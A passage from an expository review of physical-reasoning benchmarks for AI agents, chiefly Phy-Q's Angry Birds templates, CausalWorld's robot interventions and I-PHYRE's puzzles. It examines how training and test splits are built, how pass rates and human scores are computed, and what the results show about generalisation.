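In the bouncing scenario, the bird always has to bounce off a platform to reach the pig. The training templates contain three kinds of bounce. In template 6.1, the bird bounces off a flat surface onto a pig on a slope. In 6.2, it hits a low surface and bounces up to the pig, and in 6.3, it bounces off a sloping surface into a pouch that holds the pig.

Each test template repeats one of these bounces with a different target. Template 6.4 reuses the flat surface, but the pig now sits on a flat surface too. Template 6.6 combines the sloping surface from 6.3 with a pig on a slope, as in 6.1. Template 6.5 repeats the upward bounce from 6.2, and the only described difference is that the pig is big. If the layouts are as similar as the descriptions, an agent could pass 6.5 with launch angles it remembers from 6.2, and this would still count as broad generalisation.

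Some test templates look easier than the training templates. In the falling scenario, the agent trains on levels where it must choose the correct path for a block or drop two blocks on two pigs, while the test levels only require one block to fall on one pig. In the single-force scenario, the training templates require a low shot, a high shot or a particular stretch of the slingshot, while in the test templates either a low or a high shot works. A small generalisation gap in these scenarios could come partly from easier test levels.

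### Keeping aim separate from reasoning

Xue and colleagues use snooker to explain why they wanted levels that need little dexterity. A snooker player plans where the white ball should go, then has to strike it precisely. When the shot fails, it is hard to tell whether the plan or the strike was at fault. They also argue that people predict motion inaccurately and need practice to become precise, so a test that depends on precision would unfairly compare agents with ordinary people. Unlike PHYRE's templates, Phy-Q's are meant to be solvable by aiming at the right object, without hitting an exact point on it.

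An agent can use a trajectory planner to aim, so it can choose a target without calculating the launch itself. The planner calculates two possible flight paths to a point that the bird can reach directly, and returns nothing if the bird can't reach the point. Human players saw the bird's path on screen and needed 1.86 attempts per task on average, which Xue and colleagues take as evidence that the levels require little dexterity.

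The learning agents did not get the full benefit of the planner. They chose from 180 launch angles, always with the slingshot at full stretch, and had to learn where each angle would send the bird. An agent might recognise the round block in a new layout but miss it because it had learned accurate angles only for the positions in its training templates. A reader could then wrongly conclude from its score that it didn't know the rule. If the network chose a target object and the planner supplied the angle, a low score would be better evidence of poor reasoning.

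The restricted actions may also prevent some solutions. Templates 1.3 and 2.3 require a particular stretch of the slingshot, which an agent that always uses full stretch can't choose. Both are training templates, so this would lower local scores and give agents fewer useful examples for the broad test. Every manoeuvring template also depends on when the agent activates the bird's power, but the 180 actions specify only the launch angle.

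### Who decides that two levels share a rule?

Rolling a block down a ramp and rolling it along a flat surface are different problems if the agent has to judge force. Gravity keeps the block moving down the ramp after a light tap, but on a flat surface all of the block's motion comes from the bird's impact, and friction slows it down.

Xue and colleagues treat the two as one rule because they want to test strategy rather than precise prediction, and in both cases the agent should get something round moving towards the pig. This is reasonable, especially as the learning agents always shoot at full stretch and so have little control over force. But the two cases share a rule only at the level of detail the designers chose.

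Xue and colleagues also chose which scenario each template belongs to. In template 7.4, the agent has to roll the lighter round block along a flat surface to the pig. They put it in the relative weight scenario, presumably because picking the right block is the difficult part, but its description would also fit the rolling scenario.

Gamage and colleagues later criticised this way of sorting levels, arguing that existing benchmarks lack a justification for placing each task in its class. They proposed defining a scenario as a sequence of causes and effects. In their version of rolling, the bird hits a round block from the left, and the block rolls right along a surface, then hits and destroys the pig. The bird must not be able to hit the pig directly, and the block must not fall on the way.

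"Surface" here includes flat and sloping platforms, so this definition groups ramps with flat surfaces, as Phy-Q does. But it leaves out templates 3.1 and 3.4, in which the bird rolls. Their definition of sliding allows only horizontal surfaces, which excludes Phy-Q's template 5.2, where a block slides down a ramp. Their definition of bouncing requires a downward bounce off a sloping surface, so it fits at most two of Phy-Q's six bouncing templates.

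The differences show that two careful descriptions of the same scenarios, written partly by the same people, can have different boundaries. They don't show that Phy-Q's groups are wrong, because Gamage and colleagues present these definitions as examples. A written definition makes the boundary easier to check, but someone still has to decide what its terms cover, such as whether "surface" includes a ramp.

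### Can a few templates teach a rule?

The adequate-timing scenario has only one training template. In it, the agent must wait for two balls to move down a ramp before it shoots the second bird. In the test template, it must shoot the second bird before a round block closes the path to the pig. An agent could learn from training to wait for moving objects to pass, which would be the wrong thing to do in the test. More training tasks would not help, because they would all come from the template that rewards waiting.

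The relative-height scenario has a similar problem with two training templates. In 8.1, the agent has to topple a square block that stands on the taller of two supports. In 8.2, it has to hit the tallest block to start a chain of falling blocks. A sensible agent could conclude that it should aim for the tallest object. That rule also works in test template 8.3, but in 8.4 the correct target is the square block on the shorter support, because the taller support is too tall for its block to fall through the gap.

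This agent learned a rule that solves every training level, but it differs from the one the designers intended. Their rule, to move the object with the correct height, fits all four templates only because it leaves the correct height unspecified. The agent has to predict what will fall where to work out which height is correct. Template 8.4 therefore reintroduces some of the need for prediction that Phy-Q was designed to reduce.

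The relative-width scenario works better. The wider opening is the lower one in training template 9.2 and the higher one in test template 9.4, so an agent that has learned to shoot at the lower opening will fail, while one that compares widths will succeed. The other training template, in which only a small block fits through a slit, gives the agent another reason to pay attention to width.

Xue and colleagues assume that an agent that has learned the rule from the training templates should be able to use it in the others. They don't think this should take many examples. One possible method they suggest is explanation-based learning, which psychologists have used to describe how infants learn. The learner explains why its first examples turned out as they did, forms a rule from that explanation alone, and adopts the rule if it holds for a few more cases. An agent that had learned why it had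 to wait in the timing template could also work out why waiting would be a mistake in the test.

This answers the objection only for agents that already know enough about objects to explain what they see. A network that learns only from passes and failures has no basis for preferring the designers' rule over another that fits the training levels equally well. Its failure on 8.4 or the timing test is therefore weak evidence about whether it can learn physical rules. Failure on 3.6 or 9.4 is stronger evidence, because the training templates give the network better grounds for finding the right rule.

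### Is a new layout broad enough for Chollet?

Xue and colleagues take the term "broad generalisation" from Chollet and apply it to success on new templates, as a guard against memorised tricks. This use has some justification, because Phy-Q's test templates are separate designs, unlike the new CoinRun levels that Chollet counted as a test of local generalisation. A policy that is perfect on the training templates can fail on the test templates.

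But Chollet also described how to turn a video game into a test of broad generalisation. An agent would train on one game and then learn several altered versions of it, with new ways of playing as well as new levels. Its score would depend on how much practice it needed to become good at each version. For example, Chollet suggested that an agent trained on the strategy game Dota 2 could move on to other games in the same genre. Phy-Q differs from this proposal because the slingshot, the materials, the laws of motion and the goal all stay the same.

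Chollet also wanted the agent's developers not to know the altered games. Phy-Q's templates, tasks and generator are all public, so a developer can study the test levels and write the right strategy into an agent. Xue and colleagues discourage developers from using rules that apply only to Angry Birds, but they can't prevent it. The hand-written agents in their experiments, however, came from earlier Angry Birds competitions, and none of their developers had seen the Phy-Q tasks, so their results come closer to what Chollet wanted to measure.

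Phy-Q's broad test therefore measures transfer between layouts within one familiar game. When the test layouts differ substantially from the training layouts, this goes beyond Chollet's local generalisation, but it is still narrower than what he meant by broad. A later testbed, *NovPhy* (2023), comes closer to testing agents on altered games by adding novelties to Angry Birds scenarios.

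## Phy-Q: what learning agents, hand-written agents and people scored

Xue and colleagues tested nine agents and 20 people on Phy-Q. Four of the agents learned by playing, four followed hand-written rules, and one chose its shots at random. The learners did best on new tasks from familiar templates. On unfamiliar templates their pass rates fell by more than half, and the best hand-written agents scored higher than they did. People did far better than any agent. Xue and colleagues concluded that learning agents struggle to learn physical rules. That may well be true, but poor aim, short training and a restricted choice of shots could have produced much the same scores.

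### The nine agents

All four learners are deep Q-networks, like the DQN that played PHYRE. In the test, each chooses the launch angle with the highest estimated return from 180 options. The reward is 1 for passing a level and 0 for failing.

Two of the learners receive a symbolic description of the level, a 120 × 160 grid with a layer for each of 12 object types. The other two receive a screenshot, from which ResNet-18, a standard image network, extracts features. In each pair, one agent is plain and the other is relational. The plain agent estimates how promising the level is separately from how much better one angle is than another. The relational agent has an extra module that compares parts of the scene. Xue and colleagues hoped this module would learn relations between objects that also hold in other templates.

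The Phy-Q paper also tested A2C and PPO, the two policy-gradient methods that had failed on PHYRE. Neither found a good policy in a reasonable time, so the paper omits them from its results.

The hand-written agents come from AIBIRDS, an Angry Birds competition for AI that has run since 2012. Three of them are former champions:

| Agent | Titles | Main strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Datalab | 2014, 2015 | Destroy pigs or structures, or shoot at round blocks |
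| Bambirds | 2016, 2019 | Choose among nine strategies, such as starting a domino effect or hitting protective blocks |
| Eagle's Wing | 2017, 2018 | Shoot at pigs or high round objects, or destroy blocks and structures |
| Pig Shooter | None | Shoot directly at a randomly chosen pig |

The random agent picks a random release point for each shot. If the bird has a special power, the agent activates it somewhere between 50 and 80 per cent of the way along the flight path.

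### How much practice the learners had

Training alternated between playing and updating the network. Ten copies of the agent each played a randomly chosen task ten times. The network then learned from batches of 32 attempts, half of them successful, so that the many early failures didn't outweigh the few successes.

Training stopped when the network converged or reached the maximum number of update steps, which was one-fifth of the number of training tasks per template. With 80 tasks, the maximum was 16 steps. If each step was one round of playing and updating, as the description suggests, an agent in the local test played at most 1,600 times, or about 20 times per task. By comparison, the DQN on PHYRE learned from 100,000 simulated placements per task.

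On the same reading, an agent for the broad rolling test played at most 2,000 times across 300 tasks, or fewer than seven times per task. It saw more variety than a local agent but had less practice on each level. Xue and colleagues also used the same training settings everywhere to discourage tuning, so templates that needed longer training didn't get it.

### The pass rates

In the test, learners attempted each task once. The hand-written agents make some random choices, so Xue and colleagues averaged their results over five attempts per task, and those of the random agent over 50. Each percentage below therefore estimates an agent's chance of passing a level in one attempt:

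| Agent | Local test | Broad test | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learner, symbolic input | 33.5 | 12.1 | −21.4 |
| Relational learner, symbolic input | about 33 | about 14 | about −19 |
| Plain learner, screenshot | 24.9 | 10.0 | −14.9 |
| Relational learner, screenshot | about 24 | about 9 | about −15 |
| Eagle's Wing | 13.7 | 20.0 | +6.3 |
| Datalab | 14.8 | 18.8 | +4.0 |
| Bambirds | 15.4 | 17.8 | +2.4 |
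| Pig Shooter | 10.5 | 12.8 | +2.3 |
| Random agent | 3.4 | 4.3 | +0.9 |

On familiar templates, the symbolic learners passed about twice as many levels as the champions. Xue and colleagues describe the learners as having good local generalisation, but even the best of them passed an average of only 33 per cent of the new tasks from the template it had trained on. This average could mean that the agents mastered a third of the templates or that they were unreliable on all of them.

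On unfamiliar templates, the learning agents compared better with the hand-written agents than Xue and colleagues' summary suggests. They state that the learners did worse than all the hand-written agents, but the relational learner with symbolic input beat Pig Shooter. They also describe the champions' pass rates as almost double the learners'. That is true of the two screenshot agents, but the champions' average of 18.9 per cent was only about a third higher than the relational symbolic agent's rate.

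Symbolic input helped more on familiar templates than on unfamiliar ones. For the plain learners, its advantage shrank from 8.6 points to 2.1. Melnik and colleagues see the advantage as a sign that extracting information from the screenshots is itself difficult. Some of the screenshot agents' failures may therefore come from misreading the scene rather than from poor physical reasoning.

### Hand-written agents as a control

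The local average weights all 75 templates equally, while the broad average includes only the 34 test templates and weights the 15 scenarios equally. Manoeuvring supplies eight of the 75 templates, so it has 10.7 per cent of the weight in the local average but only 6.7 per cent in the broad one. Adequate timing has 2.7 per cent in the local average and 6.7 per cent in the broad one. An agent's average could therefore differ between the two tests even if its ability stayed the same.

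The hand-written agents can help check how much this matters, because they don't train on Phy-Q and every template is equally new to them. All four scored higher in the broad test, as did the random agent. The test templates, as weighted, must therefore be somewhat easier for these agents. This fits the template descriptions, since several test templates require simpler shots than the training templates in the same scenario.

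So harder levels are an unlikely explanation for the learners' drop, which may even understate how much they lost. The champions gained 4.2 points on average. With the same gain, the plain symbolic learner would have scored 37.7 per cent in the broad test, about 26 points above its actual score. This adjustment is rough, because levels that suit a hand-written agent may not suit a learner.

A better comparison would use the same 34 test templates for both scores. One learner would train on 80 tasks from a test template, and another would train on the other templates in the same scenario. Both would then attempt the test template's remaining 20 tasks. Xue and colleagues chart the local pass rate for every template, so much of the data already exists. The averages still leave little doubt that the learners did much worse on templates they hadn't trained on.

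### Where the champions' lead comes from

Two of the 15 scenarios, single force and multiple forces, require only direct shots at the pig. Hand-written agents did particularly well in them, because shooting at pigs is the basic skill of the game. Xue and colleagues report that on the other 13 scenarios, Eagle's Wing averages 11.4 per cent and Bambirds 10.2 per cent.

Eagle's Wing's average pass rate on the two direct-shot scenarios works out from these figures at 76 per cent. Its pass rates over all 15 scenarios add up to 15 × 0.1999, or about 3.00, and the other 13 scenarios contribute 13 × 0.1142, or about 1.48, which leaves 1.51 for the two direct-shot scenarios. The same calculation gives Bambirds 67 per cent. About half of each champion's broad score therefore comes from levels that don't require it to roll, drop or bounce anything.

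The champions may not outscore the best learners in the other 13 scenarios. In those scenarios, the relational symbolic learner would have a higher average than Eagle's Wing if it passed fewer than about 30 per cent of the direct-shot levels, and the plain symbolic learner would have a higher average than Bambirds if it passed fewer than 24 per cent of the direct-shot levels.

Results for individual scenarios give better evidence that hand-written rules transfer. Datalab and Eagle's Wing, which both have a rule for shooting at round objects, had the highest pass rates in the rolling scenario. Bambirds, which analyses where blocks stand in relation to pigs and prioritises protective blocks, did best in the falling and clearing-paths scenarios. These strategies worked even though neither the agents nor their developers had seen the Phy-Q levels. The hand-written agents also had to choose among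 their strategies on every level, whereas each learning agent had trained for the one scenario it faced.

Xue and colleagues go further and call the physical rules that people extract highly generalisable. Pass rates of 10 to 11 per cent outside the direct-shot scenarios only weakly support that claim. A champion may lack the right rule for a level, choose the wrong one, or choose the right one and miss the shot. Having a useful rule is evidently not enough to pass most Phy-Q levels, so a learner that fails a level may still have learned a useful rule.

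### Did the learners fail to learn the rules?

To pass a level, an agent has to choose a workable plan and then carry it out. The chance of passing is roughly

Pr(pass) = Pr(right plan) × Pr(accurate shot, given the right plan).

An agent that always knows which block to hit, but hits it a third of the time on familiar templates and an eighth of the time on unfamiliar ones, would score 33 and 12 per cent. An agent with perfect aim would get the same scores if it chose the right block that often, but unlike the first agent, it would have failed to learn the rule.

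Poor aim is a plausible explanation because the learning agents had to discover where each angle sends the bird. Their low local scores are consistent with this, since they often failed to find a shot that worked even on familiar templates.

The learners' restricted choice of shots is a different problem. The 180 actions don't specify how far to stretch the slingshot or when to activate a bird's power. The game's interface, which Xue and colleagues document with their code, accepts an activation time with each shot, but the demonstration program sends only a release point. If the learners couldn't time the power, they couldn't have solved many manoeuvring levels, whatever they had learned. The random agent varies both the stretch and the timing, so it could make some shots that the learners may not have been able to make.

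These limits can't explain the drop between the two tests, because they apply in both and affect more of the local score. Manoeuvring and the two templates that need a particular stretch make up ten of the 75 local templates, or 13 per cent of the local average. In the broad test the limits affect only manoeuvring, which is 6.7 per cent of the average. They do make comparisons with people and hand-written agents less fair to the learning agents.

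Xue and colleagues read their results as further support for the claim that deep-learning agents often exploit spurious statistical patterns. Testing this would require looking at where the agents aimed. An agent that aims at the round block in template 3.6 and narrowly misses has probably learned something about rolling, while one that repeats an angle from training after the block has moved is probably relying on a shortcut, like the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. Xue and colleagues have released play data for their agents, which may allow such a check.

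The learners passed two to three times as many unfamiliar levels as the random agent, so they carried something over from training. It may have been part of a physical rule, or only a tendency to shoot towards pigs. Three of the four learners scored below 13.3 per cent, the score an agent would get by passing every direct-shot level and no others.

### What the human score measures

Each of the 20 volunteers played two tasks from every scenario, 30 in all. They moved on after passing a task or failing it five times. Their average score was 82.9 per cent, but this is not a pass rate of the kind reported for the agents. A player who passed on attempt n received

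(6 − n) / 5

for the task, so a pass on the first attempt earned 1, a pass on the second 0.8, and a pass on the fifth 0.2. Five failures earned 0. This is the same as averaging the percentages of tasks solved within one, two, three, four and five attempts, which makes it a simpler relative of PHYRE's AUCCESS.

The players' average of 1.86 attempts doesn't show how often they passed on the first attempt. That rate would be 14 per cent if everyone who failed at first had passed on the second attempt, and 83 per cent if none of them had ever passed. Almost all the players passed within five attempts, so the true rate lies between these extremes. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 54 per cent.

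We can also apply the human scoring rule to Eagle's Wing, the agent with the highest broad pass rate. An agent with a 20 per cent chance of passing any level on any attempt would score

(20.0 + 36.0 + 48.8 + 59.0 + 67.2) / 5 = 46 per cent.

This estimate is generous because Eagle's Wing succeeds mostly in the direct-shot scenarios, where extra attempts add less, but it is still far below 82.9. People's lead over the agents therefore doesn't depend on the scoring rule, although the published gap between 83 and 20 per cent exaggerates it.

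Xue and colleagues also compared people and agents on only the templates that the people played. The learning agents in this comparison had trained on other tasks from those templates, but people still did far better overall.

The human scores show that ordinary people can solve the levels with little practice, but not how well people learn a rule from Phy-Q's training templates, because the players never trained on them. The players had lifelong experience of objects that roll, fall and bounce, and some may have played Angry Birds before. They could also watch a shot fail and correct it on the next attempt. To measure how much people learn from the templates, researchers would need to compare players who had practised on them with players who hadn't.

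### How the Phy-Q score works

In the first version of their work, Xue and colleagues defined the "Phy-Q score" as the plain average of an agent's broad pass rates over the 15 scenarios. They later replaced it with a scale modelled on IQ, on which average human performance is 100 and the random agent scores 0.

For each scenario i, let P_i be the agent's pass rate, H_i the average human score and σ_i the standard deviation of the human scores. The agent's distance from the human average, measured in human standard deviations, is

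z_i = (P_i − H_i) / σ_i.

The Phy-Q score averages these distances and rescales them:

Phy-Q = 100 + 13.58 × (z_1 + … + z_15) / 15.

The factor 13.58 gives the random agent a score of zero, so its average z is −100/13.58, or about −7.4. This means it scores about 7.4 human standard deviations below the human average. Bambirds, the highest-scoring agent, scores 14, so its average z is (14 − 100)/13.58, or about −6.3. That is about one human standard deviation better than random shooting.

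A standard IQ test uses 15 points per standard deviation, which would have put the random agent at about −10. The comparison with IQ is limited because each σ_i comes from only 20 people who played two tasks each, and an error in a small σ_i has a large effect on the score. If all 20 players had passed both tasks in a scenario on their first attempt, σ_i would have been zero and the formula would not have worked.

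### Why the rankings change

Eagle's Wing has a higher average pass rate than Bambirds (20.0 against 17.8 per cent) but a lower Phy-Q score (12 against 14). The order can reverse because Phy-Q divides by a different σ_i in each scenario, which gives more weight to scenarios where people's scores vary little.

An invented example with two scenarios shows how this happens. People average 90 per cent in both, with a standard deviation of 20 points in the first and 5 points in the second. Agent A passes 50 per cent of the levels in the first scenario and 10 per cent in the second, while agent B passes 20 and 30 per cent. Agent A has the higher average pass rate, 30 per cent against 25. But agent B gets the higher score, because its z values of −3.5 and −12 average −7.75, while agent A's values of −2 and −16 average −9. Bambirds presumably gained its place the same way, by doing better than Eagle's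 Wing in scenarios where people performed very consistently.

Pig Shooter scores −2, below the random agent, even though its average pass rate is three times as high. Xue and colleagues explain that it performs below chance because it shoots only at pigs. That may hold in scenarios where a direct shot can't succeed and a random shot sometimes does, but it doesn't hold for the overall pass rate. Pig Shooter passes 12.8 per cent of levels, close to the 13.3 per cent that an agent would get by passing every direct-shot level and nothing else. Its score is negative because small losses to the random agent in some scenarios outweighed large gains in others, which can happen only when the human standard deviations differ a great deal.

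The choice of score also affects the comparison between learners and hand-written agents. All three champions have higher pass rates than all four learners, but the plain screenshot learner and the relational symbolic learner have higher Phy-Q scores than one champion, Datalab, which scores 7. Melnik and colleagues, who judge by the published results as a whole, describe the competition agents as at most slightly better than the learners.

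Xue and colleagues checked their scale against levels from the 2021 AIBIRDS competition. Bambirds passed 27 per cent of them, Eagle's Wing and Datalab 20 per cent each, and Pig Shooter none. Eagle's Wing earned more points than Datalab, so the order matches the Phy-Q scores. Average pass rates on Phy-Q would have put Bambirds third. The match is only weak evidence for the weighting, because Pig Shooter would come last on almost any set of complex levels, and the other three agents would fall into the right order by chance one time in six.

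For most purposes, pass rates by scenario are more useful than either overall score. They show whether an agent can roll a block but not bounce a bird, and they don't depend on how much the 20 people's results varied.

### Later agents

As of December 2023, Melnik and colleagues knew of no agents tested on Phy-Q apart from those of Xue and colleagues, and no scores for newer agents seem to have appeared since. Later Angry Birds results come from other tests, such as *NovPhy* and the separate set of levels in *DeepPHY*, so they can't substitute for newer Phy-Q scores. The published Phy-Q scores are for competition programs from the 2010s and small networks that learned from scratch. They don't show how a current vision-language model would do, especially one that only had to choose a target and could leave the aiming to Phy-Q's trajectory planner.

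## CausalWorld and I-PHYRE: changing one named property at a time

A new Phy-Q template may change the surface, the moving object and the pig's position at once, so an agent's failure doesn't show which change caused it. Two other benchmarks define the differences between training and test more precisely. In CausalWorld, a simulated robot moves blocks, and researchers can change one physical property, such as mass, while keeping the others fixed. I-PHYRE, a set of 40 puzzles, keeps the physics the same and changes how the puzzles are put together. Both benchmarks give a separate score for each kind of change, which makes failures easier to diagnose, though they can only reveal weaknesses that someone thought to test for.

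### A robot with three fingers

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2021) simulates the TriFinger, a low-cost, open-source robot. (This is a different group from the Ahmed and colleagues who worked on PHYRE.) The robot has three fingers with three joints each, so an action is nine numbers. It must move blocks to fill a goal shape. The reward is the fraction of overlap between the blocks and the shape, and an episode lasts at most ten seconds per block.

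Eight generators produce the goal shapes, and each serves much the same purpose as a template. In pushing, the goal is on the floor. In picking, it is in the air, so the robot has to lift the block and hold it there. Pick and place puts a fixed obstacle between the block and the goal. The other five require the robot to stack two blocks or build towers and more complicated structures.

In CausalWorld, researchers can set the mass, size, colour and position of each block, the friction of the floor, gravity, the masses of the robot's parts and the goal shape. They can change any of these alone, even mid-episode. Ahmed and colleagues call this an intervention, a term from the study of cause and effect for setting one variable directly while leaving the others as they were. Bigger wooden toy blocks are also heavier, so a robot that drops them might be struggling with either size or weight. A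 researcher using CausalWorld can test the effect of size separately by making a block big and light.

The agent observes either a list of numbers, such as joint angles and block positions, or six images, three of the scene and three of the goal. Ahmed and colleagues count mass and gravity among the variables the agent can't observe. The agent can see that the goal has moved, but it can only find out that a block is heavy by pushing it. A test with new masses therefore requires the agent to adjust during the episode or to push in a way that works for any mass.

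### Two ranges for every property

For each property i, CausalWorld defines two ranges of values, A_i and B_i, that don't overlap. An agent can train on the A ranges of all n properties:

A = A_1 × A_2 × … × A_n.

To test one property, the researcher replaces its A range with its B range and keeps the others. Let S(π, X) be the average score of policy π when the properties come from X. The generalisation gap for property i is then

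Gap_i(π) = S(π, A) − S(π, A_1 × … × B_i × … × A_n).

The list of these gaps, one for each property, is the agent's profile.

CausalWorld comes with 12 ready-made tests, called protocols. He, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning*, list them and run each for 200 episodes:

| Protocol | What varies | Range |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing | A |
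| P1 | Block mass | A |
| P2 | Block mass | B |
| P3 | Block size | A |
| P4 | Block's starting pose | A |
| P5 | Goal pose | A |
| P6 | Starting pose and goal pose | B |
| P7 | Starting pose, goal pose and mass | A |
| P8 | Starting pose, goal pose and mass | B |
| P9 | Starting pose, goal pose, mass and floor friction | B |
| P10 | Everything | A |
| P11 | Everything | B |

The cleanest comparison is between P1 and P2, because only the range of masses differs. Comparing P8 and P9 shows the effect of adding new friction to an already difficult test. A low score on P6 is harder to interpret, since both the starting pose (position and orientation) and the goal pose are new. None of the 12 protocols draws only block size from its B range, but researchers can write their own that do.

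The A range is familiar only if the agent trained on it. For an agent that trained with a single mass, P1 already contains new masses, and P2 contains others that may be further from the one it trained with. As with the ramp levels in the shelf example, the same test can be local for one agent and broader for another.

### What varied training gains and costs

CausalWorld's documentation page *Evaluation Protocols* compares two agents that learned to push a block. One always trained with the same starting pose and the same goal. The other got a new goal from the A range in every episode, while everything else stayed fixed. The first agent overfitted to its one goal, while the second could also push the block to other goals. A test with the first agent's goal might not have revealed this difference.

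The second agent's success with new goals gives little reason to expect success with heavier blocks, because it had no more experience of different masses or sizes than the first agent. To prepare an agent for every change, a developer could randomise all the properties in every episode, a method called domain randomisation.

But randomising more properties makes it harder for the agent to start learning. In *Exploring CausalWorld*, Wang and Jin (2024) trained agents to push a block while randomly varying its size, its weight or the goal's position. The agents used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience and rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. At first, the fingers could not grip the block or work together to move it. The large reward came only when the block overlapped the goal, which almost never happened, so the stored experience contained few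 successes to learn from.

To remedy this, Wang and Jin tried starting from an agent that had already learned an easier version of the task, and they also tried introducing the variation in stages. They tried several kinds of network for learning from images, but all failed, so they instead gave the agents 56 numbers describing the robot, the block and the goal.

An agent can therefore score low under new conditions either because narrow training taught it to handle only one situation, or because its training was varied and it has not yet mastered any of it. The agent's score on the training ranges distinguishes the two cases, because only the narrowly trained agent does well there.

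### I-PHYRE: the right block at the right time

Mass and friction are numbers that a researcher can raise gradually, but the arrangement of a puzzle can't be changed so smoothly. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested several kinds of rearrangement in *I-PHYRE* while keeping density and friction the same. The group had earlier tested image classifiers on PHYRE, where the agent acts only once, before anything moves. To address this limitation, I-PHYRE ("interactive physical reasoning") has the agent act several times while objects are falling and rolling.

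Each game contains one or more red balls and a hole. The agent has 15 seconds to get every ball into the hole, and its only action is removing grey blocks. Black blocks are fixed, and blue blocks move when something hits them or they lose their support. Some games also have springs or swinging sticks.

In one game, a ball rests on a block and leans against another. If the agent removes the block underneath first, the ball drops straight down and misses the hole. If it removes the block at the side first, the ball rolls to the right, and the agent must then quickly remove a block below so that the ball falls into the hole. An agent can fail by removing the blocks in the wrong order or by acting too late.

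The 40 games form four groups of ten, which Li and colleagues call splits:

- The basic split has one game for each of ten ideas, such as support, impulse, pendulum, seesaw and spring. Agents train only on these ten games.
- The noisy split repeats the basic games with extra grey blocks. The best solution stays the same, so the agent only has to ignore the additions.
- The compositional split chains two basic games together or merges two of their ideas into a new game, which usually calls for a longer plan.
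- The multi-ball split has at least two balls. The agent must manage several movements at once, and its timing has to be more exact.

The changes in I-PHYRE isolate a single property less well than a change of mass in CausalWorld does. An extra grey block is a distraction, but it also gives the agent another possible action. A second ball can collide with the first and makes the timing tighter. Each split is named after the main difference between training and test, but other differences come with it.

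### Three ways to plan

Li and colleagues trained agents with three planning strategies. An agent that plans in advance looks at the opening scene, sets a removal time for every grey block and carries out the plan without looking again. An agent that plans on the fly observes the scene at each time step and either removes a block or waits. An agent that combines the two makes a full plan, carries out the earliest removal, looks at the new scene and revises the remaining times.

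Agents that planned in advance learned faster and more steadily than agents that kept looking as they acted. Planning in advance reduces the problem to six numbers at most. Agents that keep looking can correct their mistakes, but they have more to learn. At nearly every time step the right choice is to wait, so the few moments that call for action are easy to miss.

Some of this caution shows in the scores. Solving a game earns 1,000 points, and an agent loses 1 point for each second and 10 for each block removed, whether or not it solves the game. An agent that does nothing for 15 seconds therefore scores −15. The DQN, which planned on the fly, got this score in five of the 30 test games.

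### What agents and people scored

Li and colleagues list the reward for every game, so it is possible to count how many each agent solved. The table shows the results for PPO and A2C, with the average for people alongside:

| Player | Basic | Noisy | Compositional | Multi-ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, up to five attempts | 9.2 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| PPO, in advance | 9 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| PPO, combined | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
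| PPO, on the fly | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| A2C, in advance | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| A2C, combined | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| A2C, on the fly | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Random agent | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The best agent, PPO planning in advance, solved only one fewer game than it had among the familiar games when extra blocks appeared, but six fewer when the games combined familiar ideas. Its total of 14 out of 30 unfamiliar games does not show this difference. It solved three multi-ball games, no more than the random agent did, so there is no evidence that it had learned anything useful for several balls.

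Li and colleagues also made ten near-copies of the basic games, with objects in different positions and at different angles. With planning in advance, A2C's average reward stayed at 862, while PPO's fell from 862 to 763, which corresponds to about one more failure. Local generalisation was therefore good, even though each agent had trained on only ten games, compared with 1,600 training tasks for PHYRE's agents.

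The compositional games are inherently harder, which explains part of the drop. Li and colleagues needed far more tries to find solutions to these games by random sampling than to the others. The random agent's results also fell, from four games to one. But PPO's drop, from nine to three, is larger, and PPO had little trouble with the noisy games, which were also harder for the random agent.

Each split has only ten games, and the table counts one result per game, so a difference of one or two games between agents may be chance. The difference between eight games in the noisy split and three in the compositional split is more convincing, especially because the combined version of PPO shows nearly the same pattern.

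Li and colleagues analysed the failures by checking whether agents had removed the blocks in the same order as an expert. In the basic games, every failure came from bad timing. Timing was also the main problem in the noisy games, so the extra blocks made it harder to carry out a plan. In the compositional games, the agents mostly chose the wrong order, so combining ideas made it harder to find a plan.

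Other methods did no better. Li and colleagues trained classifiers to judge from the opening scene whether a sequence of removals would succeed. The most accurate scored 87.5 per cent on basic games but at most about 60 per cent on each of the other splits, where guessing gives 50. They also gave GPT-4, a language model from 2023, the positions of the objects as numbers. Its average rewards correspond to about one solved game in each split except the compositional one, where it solved none. (*DeepPHY* later adapted the games for vision-language models by numbering the blocks in the images.)

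### How far ahead were people?

The 46 people in the study played all 40 games. They had up to five attempts at each game, and only the best one counted, whereas the agents' results come from a single attempt. This difference exaggerates the human lead, as did the scoring of people on Phy-Q.

If a player's chance of success is p on every attempt, the chance of solving a game within five attempts is

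1 − (1 − p)^5.

This equals 83 per cent when p is about 30 per cent, so people's success on the first attempt at compositional and multi-ball games could have been close to PPO's three in ten. It was probably higher, though Li and colleagues' figures aren't enough to confirm this. Some games are easier than others, and a game that everyone solves at once raises the first-attempt average more than this calculation allows.

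The change in human scores between basic and compositional games is more informative than the scores themselves. People solved 92 per cent of basic games and 83 per cent of compositional ones, while PPO fell from 90 to 30 per cent. More attempts can't easily explain why people's scores fell so much less, although they do help to hide drops in first-attempt success. People had also played other games in the study by the time they reached many of the test games and, like Phy-Q's players, had lifelong experience of objects.

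### Reading a profile

An invented example shows what a profile adds to an average. Two robots learn to move blocks to a goal. In training, the blocks weigh between 50 and 100 grams. The robots push cubes up a ramp and roll cylinders along a flat floor, but they never meet a cylinder on a ramp. Afterwards, a researcher changes one thing at a time and records the percentage of successes:

| Test | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
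|---|---|---|
| Same ranges as in training | 90 | 90 |
| Heavier blocks | 20 | 85 |
| New floor friction | 80 | 80 |
| Larger blocks | 85 | 80 |
| New goal positions | 85 | 85 |
| Cylinder on a ramp | 80 | 20 |
| Average of the five changed tests | 70 | 70 |

Both robots have an average gap of 20 points, but they need different remedies. Robot 1 copes with the new arrangement but fails when the mass changes. It may always push with about the same force, which is enough for a 100-gram block but too little for a 200-gram one. Training it with more masses might help, as might giving it a memory of how the block responded to the last push.

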